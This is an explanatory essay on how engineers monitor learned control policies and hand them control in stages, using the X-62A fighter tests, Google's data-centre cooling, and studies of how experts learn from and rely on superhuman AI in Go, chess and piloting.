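For complicated machines, it can be hard to find a barrier function that always leaves a permitted command. Researchers sometimes train a neural network to serve as one, but they then need formal verification to prove that it works, just as they do for a learned policy. Ladner and colleagues include 12 such cases, in which the verifier must show that a machine starting in the safe region can never leave it. Three tools settled all 12, and half of the learned safety functions failed.

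### Evidence from flight

The best-known example in aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. The US Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares that path with a terrain map. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

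The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness during hard turns. This is good evidence for the Simplex idea, because the system needs no model of what the pilot is thinking or why the aircraft is diving. The evidence is less direct for learned policies, which may approach the limits more often than a human or in different ways. Auto GCAS also covers only collisions with the ground, so an aircraft could obey its limit and still hit another aircraft.

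Learned policies have flown less under such protection, but they have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16. Its monitor covers more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. Flights in which the monitor never acts are weak evidence that it works, so testers also have to trigger it deliberately, at a safe height, and check that the fallback recovers the aircraft each time.

### What aviation regulators have proposed

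Developers of aircraft software normally show that every part of the code serves a written requirement. They cannot do this for the individual numbers inside a trained network, so regulators have had to look for other kinds of evidence.

In Europe, this work was still at the proposal stage in the latest published documents. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drew up detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It opened a three-month consultation on them in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence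 in aviation* (2025).

Many policies that outperform experts would fit poorly within this first step. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the new rules, bases them on the second issue of the agency's machine learning guidance. EASA added reinforcement learning and Level 3, "advanced automation", only in a proposed third issue. At Level 3, the person responsible may be remote or absent. A policy trained by trial and error to fly without a pilot would need both additions. The third issue is exploratory guidance, so it does not mean that EASA has accepted such a policy for use.

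In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in service, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses. The distinction matters because a proof holds only for one set of weights, while a monitor's guarantee can still hold after the policy is updated, provided that the machine and the fallback stay the same.

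Run-time assurance appeals to regulators for a practical reason: the parts that enforce the limit can be conventional software, which regulators already know how to assess. The standards organisation ASTM International has published a practice, F3269, for using run-time assurance to keep complex aircraft functions within bounds. The policy still needs testing, because one that constantly triggers the fallback may be safe but impractical to fly with.

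### The price of a limit

A cautious monitor interrupts the policy when nothing is wrong. If the designers assume wet-road braking of 4 m/s², the monitor acts about 10 m earlier than necessary on every dry road. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even if only one check in a million wrongly triggers the fallback, this will happen about once every 28 hours.

Needless interventions can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and people tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. That order suits a fighter that often flies low on purpose. A passenger aircraft has little reason to fly close to a mountain, so its designers could use a much larger safety margin.

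A limit can also remove the policy's only good response, as the minimum heating power did on the DIII-D tokamak. Limits can conflict, such as when climbing away from the ground would bring an aircraft closer to another one above it. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit takes priority, and test the policy and its monitor together. Training with the monitor switched on can help the policy work within the limits, but it may also teach the policy to rely on being stopped. Penalising every intervention during training is a sensible precaution.

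The hardest problem is a requirement that nobody wrote down. The policy that made TCV's plasma rounder met every target the team had set, so a proof or a monitor based on those targets would not have detected a fault. Experts can still help, because they know many of the ways a flight or an experiment can go wrong, and a counterexample gives them something specific to judge.

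## Handing over control in stages in fighter aircraft and data centres

A limit protects only against the dangers its designers thought of. Engineers therefore also hand over control gradually, starting where a mistake does little harm and letting the policy do more as the evidence builds. How they do this depends on how much time people have to step in. A fighter can crash within seconds, while operators of a cooling system usually have minutes to respond.

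### Six stages

Engineers divide up the handover in different ways, but a cautious version has six stages.

| Stage | Evidence that permits the next stage | What sends the policy back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Good results across varied conditions, including faults and limits | Data from the real machine that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| 2. Running alongside the usual controller, without control | Commands arrive on time and stay within limits, and the policy's predictions come true | Forbidden commands, or sensor readings unlike those in training |
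| 3. Advice that a person carries out | Results at least as good as the usual method's | Worse results, or refusals that turn out to be justified |
| 4. Control, with a person ready to take over | Long periods without a takeover, and successful practice takeovers | A takeover or automatic override that nobody can explain |
| 5. Wider conditions | Good results in every condition the job involves, and a fallback that works without help | A failure in a new condition |
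| 6. Less supervision | No stage follows, but monitoring continues | A serious incident, or a change to the machine |

Before a stage begins, testers should write down the evidence they require from it, or they will be tempted to accept whatever they get. A new version of the policy also has to repeat the earlier stages, at least briefly, because the previous results came from the old version.

Testers learn less from running a policy alongside the operator when the policy outperforms experts than when it copies them. If the policy's command differs from the operator's, testers can't tell which was better, because only the operator's command took effect. But they can still check the policy's predictions. For example, a cooling policy can predict how much power the plant will use under the operator's settings, and testers can later compare that prediction with the meter reading.

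The advisory stage provides the first evidence of what happens when people follow the policy's recommendations, but only for the recommendations they accept. If operators reject the strangest tenth of them, those commands will be carried out for the first time under direct control.

In the fourth stage, the person needs enough room to recover the machine. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a plan for flight-testing a neural network that controls an aircraft as it follows another. The team would simulate every scenario before flying it and leave a buffer so that a safety pilot could still recover the aircraft after it crossed a safety boundary.

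### The X-62A programme

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, used it to test AI in dogfights. Their programme, Air Combat Evolution, began in 2019.

*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the policies learned from billions of simulated runs instead of from pilots' flights. In August 2020, the winner of a tournament between AI programs defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, told reporters that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation. Those simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the team added one only before the live flights. The simulated jets could therefore turn harder than real ones, so the wins are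 weak evidence about the policies that later flew.

The team had planned to fly the policies on smaller aircraft next. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the team skipped this stage and saved "a year or more". In early December 2022, policies from four developers flew the X-62A over several days. Their opponents were simulated, so the aircraft could not collide with them. Hefron reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results, which he said were to be expected.

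Skipping a stage would have been much riskier in an ordinary jet. The X-62A has *safety trips*, which engineers proved in the late 1990s and left unchanged for the AI. When the aircraft approaches one of more than 200 limits, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the school rated every AI flight test "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16. The trips did not depend on anything the team would have learned from the smaller aircraft, which makes skipping that stage easier to defend.

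In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to offensive ones. This order was presumably safer because a pursuing human pilot can control the distance and break off. In the final nose-to-nose engagements, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

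The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights or, according to Hefron, during the flights leading up to them. The safety system could still have disconnected the AI automatically, even several times in one flight, without a pilot pressing the switch. The number of automatic disconnections would therefore be more informative, but the Air Force's announcement does not give it.

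Hefron declined to give the results against human pilots, saying they were classified. The strongest public hint came from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the remark, but it is unclear whether he meant simulations or real flights. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that the AI could fly a dogfight under supervision, but almost none that it flew better than the pilots.

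### What the 21 flights can show

The programme reported 21 test flights, but accounts differ on whether these include the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before them. The Air Force's account, by Kohler, gives 21 as the total in a passage covering events from the AI's installation to the dogfights. A Defense Department update cited by DefenseScoop dates the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the month of the dogfights, so the official figure probably includes them. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that the combat tests continued in 2024, so the figure does not cover the whole programme. In May 2024, Kendall rode in the X-62A while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour, as Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

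The system changed over the 21 flights, so their number matters less than it seems. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. They retrained the AI daily, rewrote flight control laws overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. On some flights, the two pilots on board switched between several policies.

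If a single policy had flown all 21 flights without a failure, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 13%, by the calculation used for the racing drones. The X-62A flights don't establish even that limit for any one version of the policy, because each version may have flown only once or twice.

The rapid changes were still a sensible way to develop the AI. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trips with letting the team update a policy and fly it again within hours without raising new safety issues. But each change resets the record of the policy's own reliability to zero. Before anyone removes the safety pilot, the developers would need to stop changing the policy and fly the final version many times.

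### Other aircraft in 2025 and 2026

An aircraft can be at two stages of the handover at once. In tests on Sweden's Gripen E in May and June 2025, Centaur, an AI made by the German company Helsing, flew the jet through long-range combat manoeuvres but only told the pilot when to fire the simulated weapons. A safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*.

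The tests consisted of three flights, the last against a crewed Gripen D. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes switched off data from the command network. Switching off the data was a good test, because an enemy might jam it. But three flights can cover only a few combinations of these conditions, and Saab, the aircraft's maker, did not announce who won.

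The X-62A tests also expanded to new conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what its tests had left out, including real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, the Air Force tested the first of these by letting AI steer the X-62A using live data from an infrared sensor. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 interceptions of airborne targets in eight flights but not the number of failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

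The Air Force tested additional safety rules on the X-62A in the same month. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in separate flights, a filter based on barrier functions kept the aircraft within its limits in all 14 scenarios, although a human pilot, not an AI, was trying to break them.

By July 2026, AI was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control, and DARPA (2026) plans to test several such aircraft together. Flying them together is a large step even if each policy flies well alone, as the collisions between racing drones showed.

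For the next stage, the Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly beside a crewed fighter and take directions from its pilot. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to one of them (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). This is weaker supervision than a safety pilot in the cockpit, because the F-22 pilot also has to fly the F-22.

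An accident had already shown that a change of aircraft can introduce new faults. On 6 April 2026, an uncrewed YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

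The AI that chooses combat manoeuvres did not cause the YFQ-42A crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that this AI is separate software that gives instructions to the autopilot. Years of flights in the X-62A could not have revealed the fault, because the X-62A has different flight controls. When a policy moves to a new machine, engineers have to test the conventional parts it relies on as carefully as the policy itself.

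The crash stopped the YFQ-42A's flights for six weeks while General Atomics corrected the software. By December, the aircraft had fired a missile at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

### Google's data centres

Google's cooling system began by advising its operators, a stage for which there was no time in the fighters. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built an AI that recommended settings for the equipment that cools Google's servers, and operators decided whether to use them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more machines. But implementing the recommendations took too much effort, and the operators asked whether the AI could make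 similar savings without them.

In the version that Google announced in 2018, the AI controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system goes through four steps:

1. A program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that different combinations of settings would produce.
3. The program rejects settings whose effects it cannot predict confidently and those that break the operators' safety rules. It chooses the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.
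4. The data centre's own control system checks the choice against a separate set of limits before applying it.

The confidence check matters because the program chooses among billions of possible settings. Suppose 1,000 settings all use the same amount of energy, and the network's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3%. The setting with the lowest predicted energy use will typically appear to save about 10%, although it saves nothing. Choosing the lowest prediction therefore tends to select the network's errors. Rejecting uncertain predictions reduces this problem, but the limits in the fourth step are still useful because the network can be confident and wrong.

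Operators can exit AI control at any time. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. The old rules remain available as a backup, and Google designed the transfer so that the equipment does not suddenly jump to new settings. Google also accepted smaller savings at first by restricting the AI to a narrower range of conditions than the plant could handle. It planned to widen the range later.

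The saving was 12% when direct control began and around 30% about nine months later. Both figures measure energy used per unit of cooling, not the data centre's total electricity use. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period.

The results compare the plant's performance under AI control with its earlier performance, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement. The published results run from September 2017 to July 2018, and cooling takes less energy in cold weather. Google could have separated the AI's effect from the others by switching between the AI and the old rules on randomly chosen days. This would have been easy because the system already allowed smooth transfers in both directions.

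DeepMind and Google later tested a related method with the building-equipment company Trane at two other facilities, and in 2022 they reported savings of about 9% and 13%. These figures are a better guide than the earlier 30% to what a new customer might expect, though they do not refute it, because the buildings and equipment were different.

The operators' published reactions are favourable, though Google chose which ones to print. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said it was "amazing" to see the AI use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A record of how often operators switched the AI off, and why, would be more useful for deciding whether to supervise it less.

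### How much time people have

A person is a real safeguard only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm.

The table compares the two cases with two machines discussed earlier.

| Machine | Time until harm | Can people undo the harm? | What has to act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Probably minutes | Usually, by restoring the old settings | The local control system or an operator |
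| Stanford's model helicopter | Seconds or less | No, but they can replace the helicopter | The safety pilot |
| X-62A flying nose to nose | About a second | No | Automatic protection |
| Plasma in the TCV tokamak | A few milliseconds | Usually, by starting another discharge | An automatic controller |

If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed in the X-62A tests, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Kendall said the best pilots need a few tenths of a second to react. A safety pilot who took 0.3 seconds would have had 0.8 seconds left. In that time, even a 7 g turn moves an aircraft only a little over 20 metres off its original path.

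That estimate leaves out the time to decide, and a pilot who waits to see whether an unfamiliar manoeuvre is a mistake may wait too long. Safety pilots therefore need simple rules, such as a minimum distance below which they disengage the AI, whatever they think of its flying.

The automatic protection can also be hard to trust in the moment. Gray said that after a safety trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. A pilot who has not practised this might interfere with a recovery that is working.

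Engineers make the early stages safer for fast machines by reducing the harm a mistake can do, as the X-62A team did with simulated opponents. They can rely more on people when the machines are slow. A data-centre operator who switches off the AI without good reason wastes a little energy. In a dogfight, Kendall argued, people can watch the AI, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". If he is right, a human override will be much less useful in war than it was in testing, when losing a dogfight did not matter.

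### How staging goes wrong

A policy can pass every early stage because the dangerous situation never came up. If a certain combination of weather and sensor faults occurs once in 500 flights, a programme of 21 flights has only about a 4% chance of encountering it. A cooling system that starts work in September will run for months before its first summer heatwave. Testers can create some rare conditions deliberately, as Saab did by switching off data. They can also choose not to count time spent in easy conditions as evidence about hard ones.

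Large exercises can uncover problems that single flights miss. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Air Force was preparing to include its uncrewed fighters in one for the first time. Even a large exercise tests only the conditions that its organisers thought of.

Supervisors also lose practice as the policy improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled but leaves them to handle rare emergencies. A long period without takeovers can therefore make the next one more dangerous. Regular drills help. For a policy that outperforms its supervisors, the drills should concentrate on bringing the machine to safety, which doesn't require matching the policy's best performance.

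The backup can become outdated in a similar way. Suppose a cooling AI spends two years running the plant with colder water and more machines than the old rules used. If the AI then fails, the plant goes back to rules that were not written for its current condition. Operators can check for this problem safely by returning to the old rules for a day every few months, while the AI is still available to resume control.

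Deadlines create pressure to move to the next stage before the evidence is ready. The Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, as Stassis (2026) reports in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*. When the YFQ-42A crashed, officials expected to choose an aircraft for production within six months. In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response to the crash supported accepting risk in testing instead of in operations, which would "accelerate the program towards fielding".

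His argument has some force, because losing an uncrewed prototype over a desert is much better than discovering the same fault in service, and a test programme that never breaks anything may be too cautious. But the argument holds only if a failure can still delay the next stage. Helfrich also said that overall progress "never missed a beat", which is reassuring about the schedule but is no evidence that the aircraft is ready. One protection is to let someone who is not responsible for the deadline decide whether the policy moves to the next stage, using criteria the programme set before testing began.

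## Letting experts study the policy and decide whether to adopt it

After a policy passes every stage of testing, the pilots, engineers and players who could use it still have to decide whether to. They can go by its results, or they can first try to understand how it makes its choices. Go and chess provide the best evidence on whether experts can understand a policy that beats them, because both games have long records of human play. Studies of pilots, and of people solving problems with an AI adviser, come closer to showing whether understanding a policy helps people trust it when they should.

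### How Go players responded to AlphaGo

In the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo won the game, and the match 4–1. Lee said the experience made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right, and that he had realised "I must study Go more".

Other professionals seem to have reached the same conclusion. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to score each one:

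quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's choice − chance of winning after the human's move).

If KataGo gives its own choice a 52% chance of winning and the human's move 49%, the quality of the human's move is 97%. Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence missing from every earlier game in their database. The earlier this move came, the more novel they considered the game. Novelty tends to fall over time, because each recorded game leaves fewer new sequences to find, but it jumped after 2016.

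Before AlphaGo, leaving the known sequences usually lowered the quality of a player's moves. The table shows average move quality in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI. I calculated the averages from the study's regression, which adjusts for differences between players and between stages of the game.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
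| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

The cost of trying something new fell from about 0.6 points to 0.1.

Players could have produced these results by memorising what the programs did, so the team tested this in four ways. It left out the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. Finally, the team added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database and dated them just before superhuman AI arrived. The rise in novelty hardly changed, so players were not simply repeating sequences from those games.

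These tests make it unlikely that rote copying explains the whole improvement, but they don't show that the players could say why the new moves were better. The study also has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and it leaves open whether novelty caused the better play. It used KataGo to evaluate play, so a player who picked up the program's errors would also score well. KataGo evaluates ordinary positions well, but its defeats by ring attacks show that it can be badly wrong about strange ones.

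Nobody could tell the professionals why AlphaGo chose its moves. They decided the moves were worth studying because AlphaGo won, and any understanding came afterwards.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out ideas from the programs' games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for ideas inside AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters.

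When AlphaZero considers a position, its search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The network represents each position along these lines as a long list of numbers, z. The team looked for a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred line a higher score than the rejected one at every step t:

v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t).

Many lists would satisfy this, so the method picks a simple one, in which most weights are zero. Each such list is a candidate *concept*, an idea that might explain why AlphaZero chooses one plan over another. The team took its candidates from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because ideas the network learned late are more likely to be difficult.

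Most candidates were useless for teaching, so the team filtered them twice:

1. **Can another player learn it?** The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. **Is it new to humans?** The team tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. It kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

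Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

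| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Together, the four went from 25% correct to 47%.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where it tempts the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance slightly exposes the opponent's king, which makes it worthwhile several moves later to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That trade would lose the game if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it, and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

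Another concept involved valuing space on the board above extra pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted their older habits more.

Four players are too few to show how well other grandmasters would learn. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. A cruder test gives weaker evidence of improvement. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18.

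A bigger problem is that the study had no control group, so the grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles tend to have surprising answers. The team acknowledges this possibility, although it thinks players at this level already look for surprising moves. To guard against a similar problem with its computer student, the team trained a copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games and found that it learned the concepts less well. A second group of grandmasters could have served as a similar control by studying solutions to unrelated puzzles.

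The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero. A grandmaster who had learned to predict its mistakes along with its good moves would score just as well. Someone deciding when to trust AlphaZero would need a different test that includes some positions where it is wrong.

Experts can also understand why a move is better and still have good reason not to play it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) reports that the lines chess programs recommend often require a longer series of exact moves than most players can manage. A player who cannot find the follow-up moves may therefore lose with a move that would win for the program.

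### A scheduling formula that engineers can read

Another way to get an understandable policy is to look for one that people can read from the start. Google did this for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, it cannot accept more jobs, so those processors sit idle.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and revise programs, and keeps the versions that score best in automatic tests. It found a formula for ranking machines that could take a job:

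score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

In this formula, c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 8 processors and 32 GB free, so c and m are both 0.25 and the score is −2.5. Another has 8 processors but only 10 GB free, so m is 0.8 and the score is about −4.6. Borg ranks the first machine higher. On the second, the job would leave six processors free but only 2 GB of memory.

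An engineer can see from the formula that it favours machines where the job would use processors and memory in equal proportion. The engineer can also see that it might fail when a job requests no memory, because it would divide by zero. Finding a similar fault in a neural network could take a long search.

The paper *AlphaEvolve* reports that Google chose the formula over a deep reinforcement learning approach because the formula is easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. The formula also performed better, so the choice doesn't show how much performance Google would have given up for readability. Some chip engineers also prefer layouts they can understand, but AlphaChip's critics also doubted its results.

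Reading the formula was not enough to show that it worked, so Google tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then introduced it across all its data centres and measured the result. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it had been in use for more than a year. The risk was small because the formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad score could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine without room for it.

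Readable output matters most when a mistake would be harder to contain. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the low-level code for a core calculation in a language model and made it 32% faster. Human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input.

### Trusting a policy too much or too little

A pilot in a dogfight has no time to read a formula and must decide from moment to moment how closely to watch the AI. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, defines misplaced trust by comparing three probabilities of success: the pilot's own, the AI's, and the pilot's estimate of the AI's.

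- **Too much trust:** estimate of the AI > pilot > AI.
- **Too little trust:** estimate of the AI < pilot < AI.

Suppose a pilot would succeed 80% of the time and the AI 90%. A pilot who thinks the AI succeeds only 70% of the time trusts it too little and will take over when they shouldn't. Trusting the AI too much means leaving it in control when the pilot would do better, which can't happen if the AI is better in every situation. Few policies are that good, so a pilot who rightly leaves the AI in control during ordinary combat could still be wrong to do so after a sensor fails.

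Researchers at the University of Iowa have measured pilots' trust in AI during flight, using instrumented L-29 jet trainers. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), nine pilots managed a wider battle while an AI flew their aircraft in a dogfight. Over nine live-flight scenarios, the team recorded how often the pilots disengaged the AI, how they divided their gaze between checking it and doing their other work, and their mental workload. It compared these measures with the pilots' own ratings of their trust.

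The measurements can show that a pilot trusts the AI, but not whether that trust is justified. A pilot who hardly looks at the AI may have judged it correctly or may have stopped paying attention. Highland and colleagues did not classify the trust they measured as appropriate, excessive or insufficient, leaving that to future work.

In a later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots do combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an AI appeared to be flying. When a system guided their attention, the pilots did better at their tasks, had a lower mental workload and trusted the AI more. The first two changes are clearly useful, but more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before.

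Taylor points out that a display meant to correct a pilot's trust in the AI must sometimes lower it. His team's prototype showed whether the AI was winning, its estimated chance of victory in the next 30 seconds, and a warning before hard turns. Pilots found it useful to see whether the AI was winning. The chance of victory was hard to calculate, and an unreliable estimate could mislead them.

The person in charge may be in a different aircraft from the one the AI controls. Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) describes a 2024 test with Lockheed Martin in which someone aboard another jet assigned targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which then worked together against two mock enemies.

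### Why experts may ignore better advice

Studies on the ground can measure correct reliance more easily, because the researchers know when the AI is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Reliance also differs from trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

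Experts are more prone than non-experts to under-reliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts discounted superior advice in favour of their own judgement, while novices followed even poor advice. In three conditions of the experiment in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors went wrong despite a correct AI suggestion more often than members of the public did. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave its reasons in text.

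The cost of each kind of mistake depends on how good the adviser is. If the AI is right with probability p, and a person accepts a share a of its correct answers and corrects a share r of its wrong ones, the person's accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × r.

If an AI is right 99% of the time, rejecting one in twenty of its correct answers lowers its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while correcting every one of its mistakes would raise it by only 1 point. An expert who often overrules such a policy will therefore usually do worse than one who never does. But this calculation counts every mistake equally, and one of the policy's rare mistakes may destroy the aircraft.

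### Explanations that raise confidence but not accuracy

Giving experts an explanation may help them tell good advice from bad, or it may only make them feel surer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 27 people solving visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to work out. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either written reasons or an image highlighting the parts of the puzzle that had influenced that answer. They could change their own answer each time.

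| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy. Most participants would have done better by always following the AI, which the researchers had told them was right about 76% of the time. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to accept an answer that contradicted theirs, which may be part of why experts resist adopting a policy.

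The result was different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its reasons scored 72.5%, better than the AI. They accepted more of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% without the reasons. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large.

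A likely explanation is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question step by step, but can't easily do this with a written account of a visual pattern. If this is right, explanations should help experts most when they contain something the experts can test, as AlphaZero's lines of play do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) supports this, finding that explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

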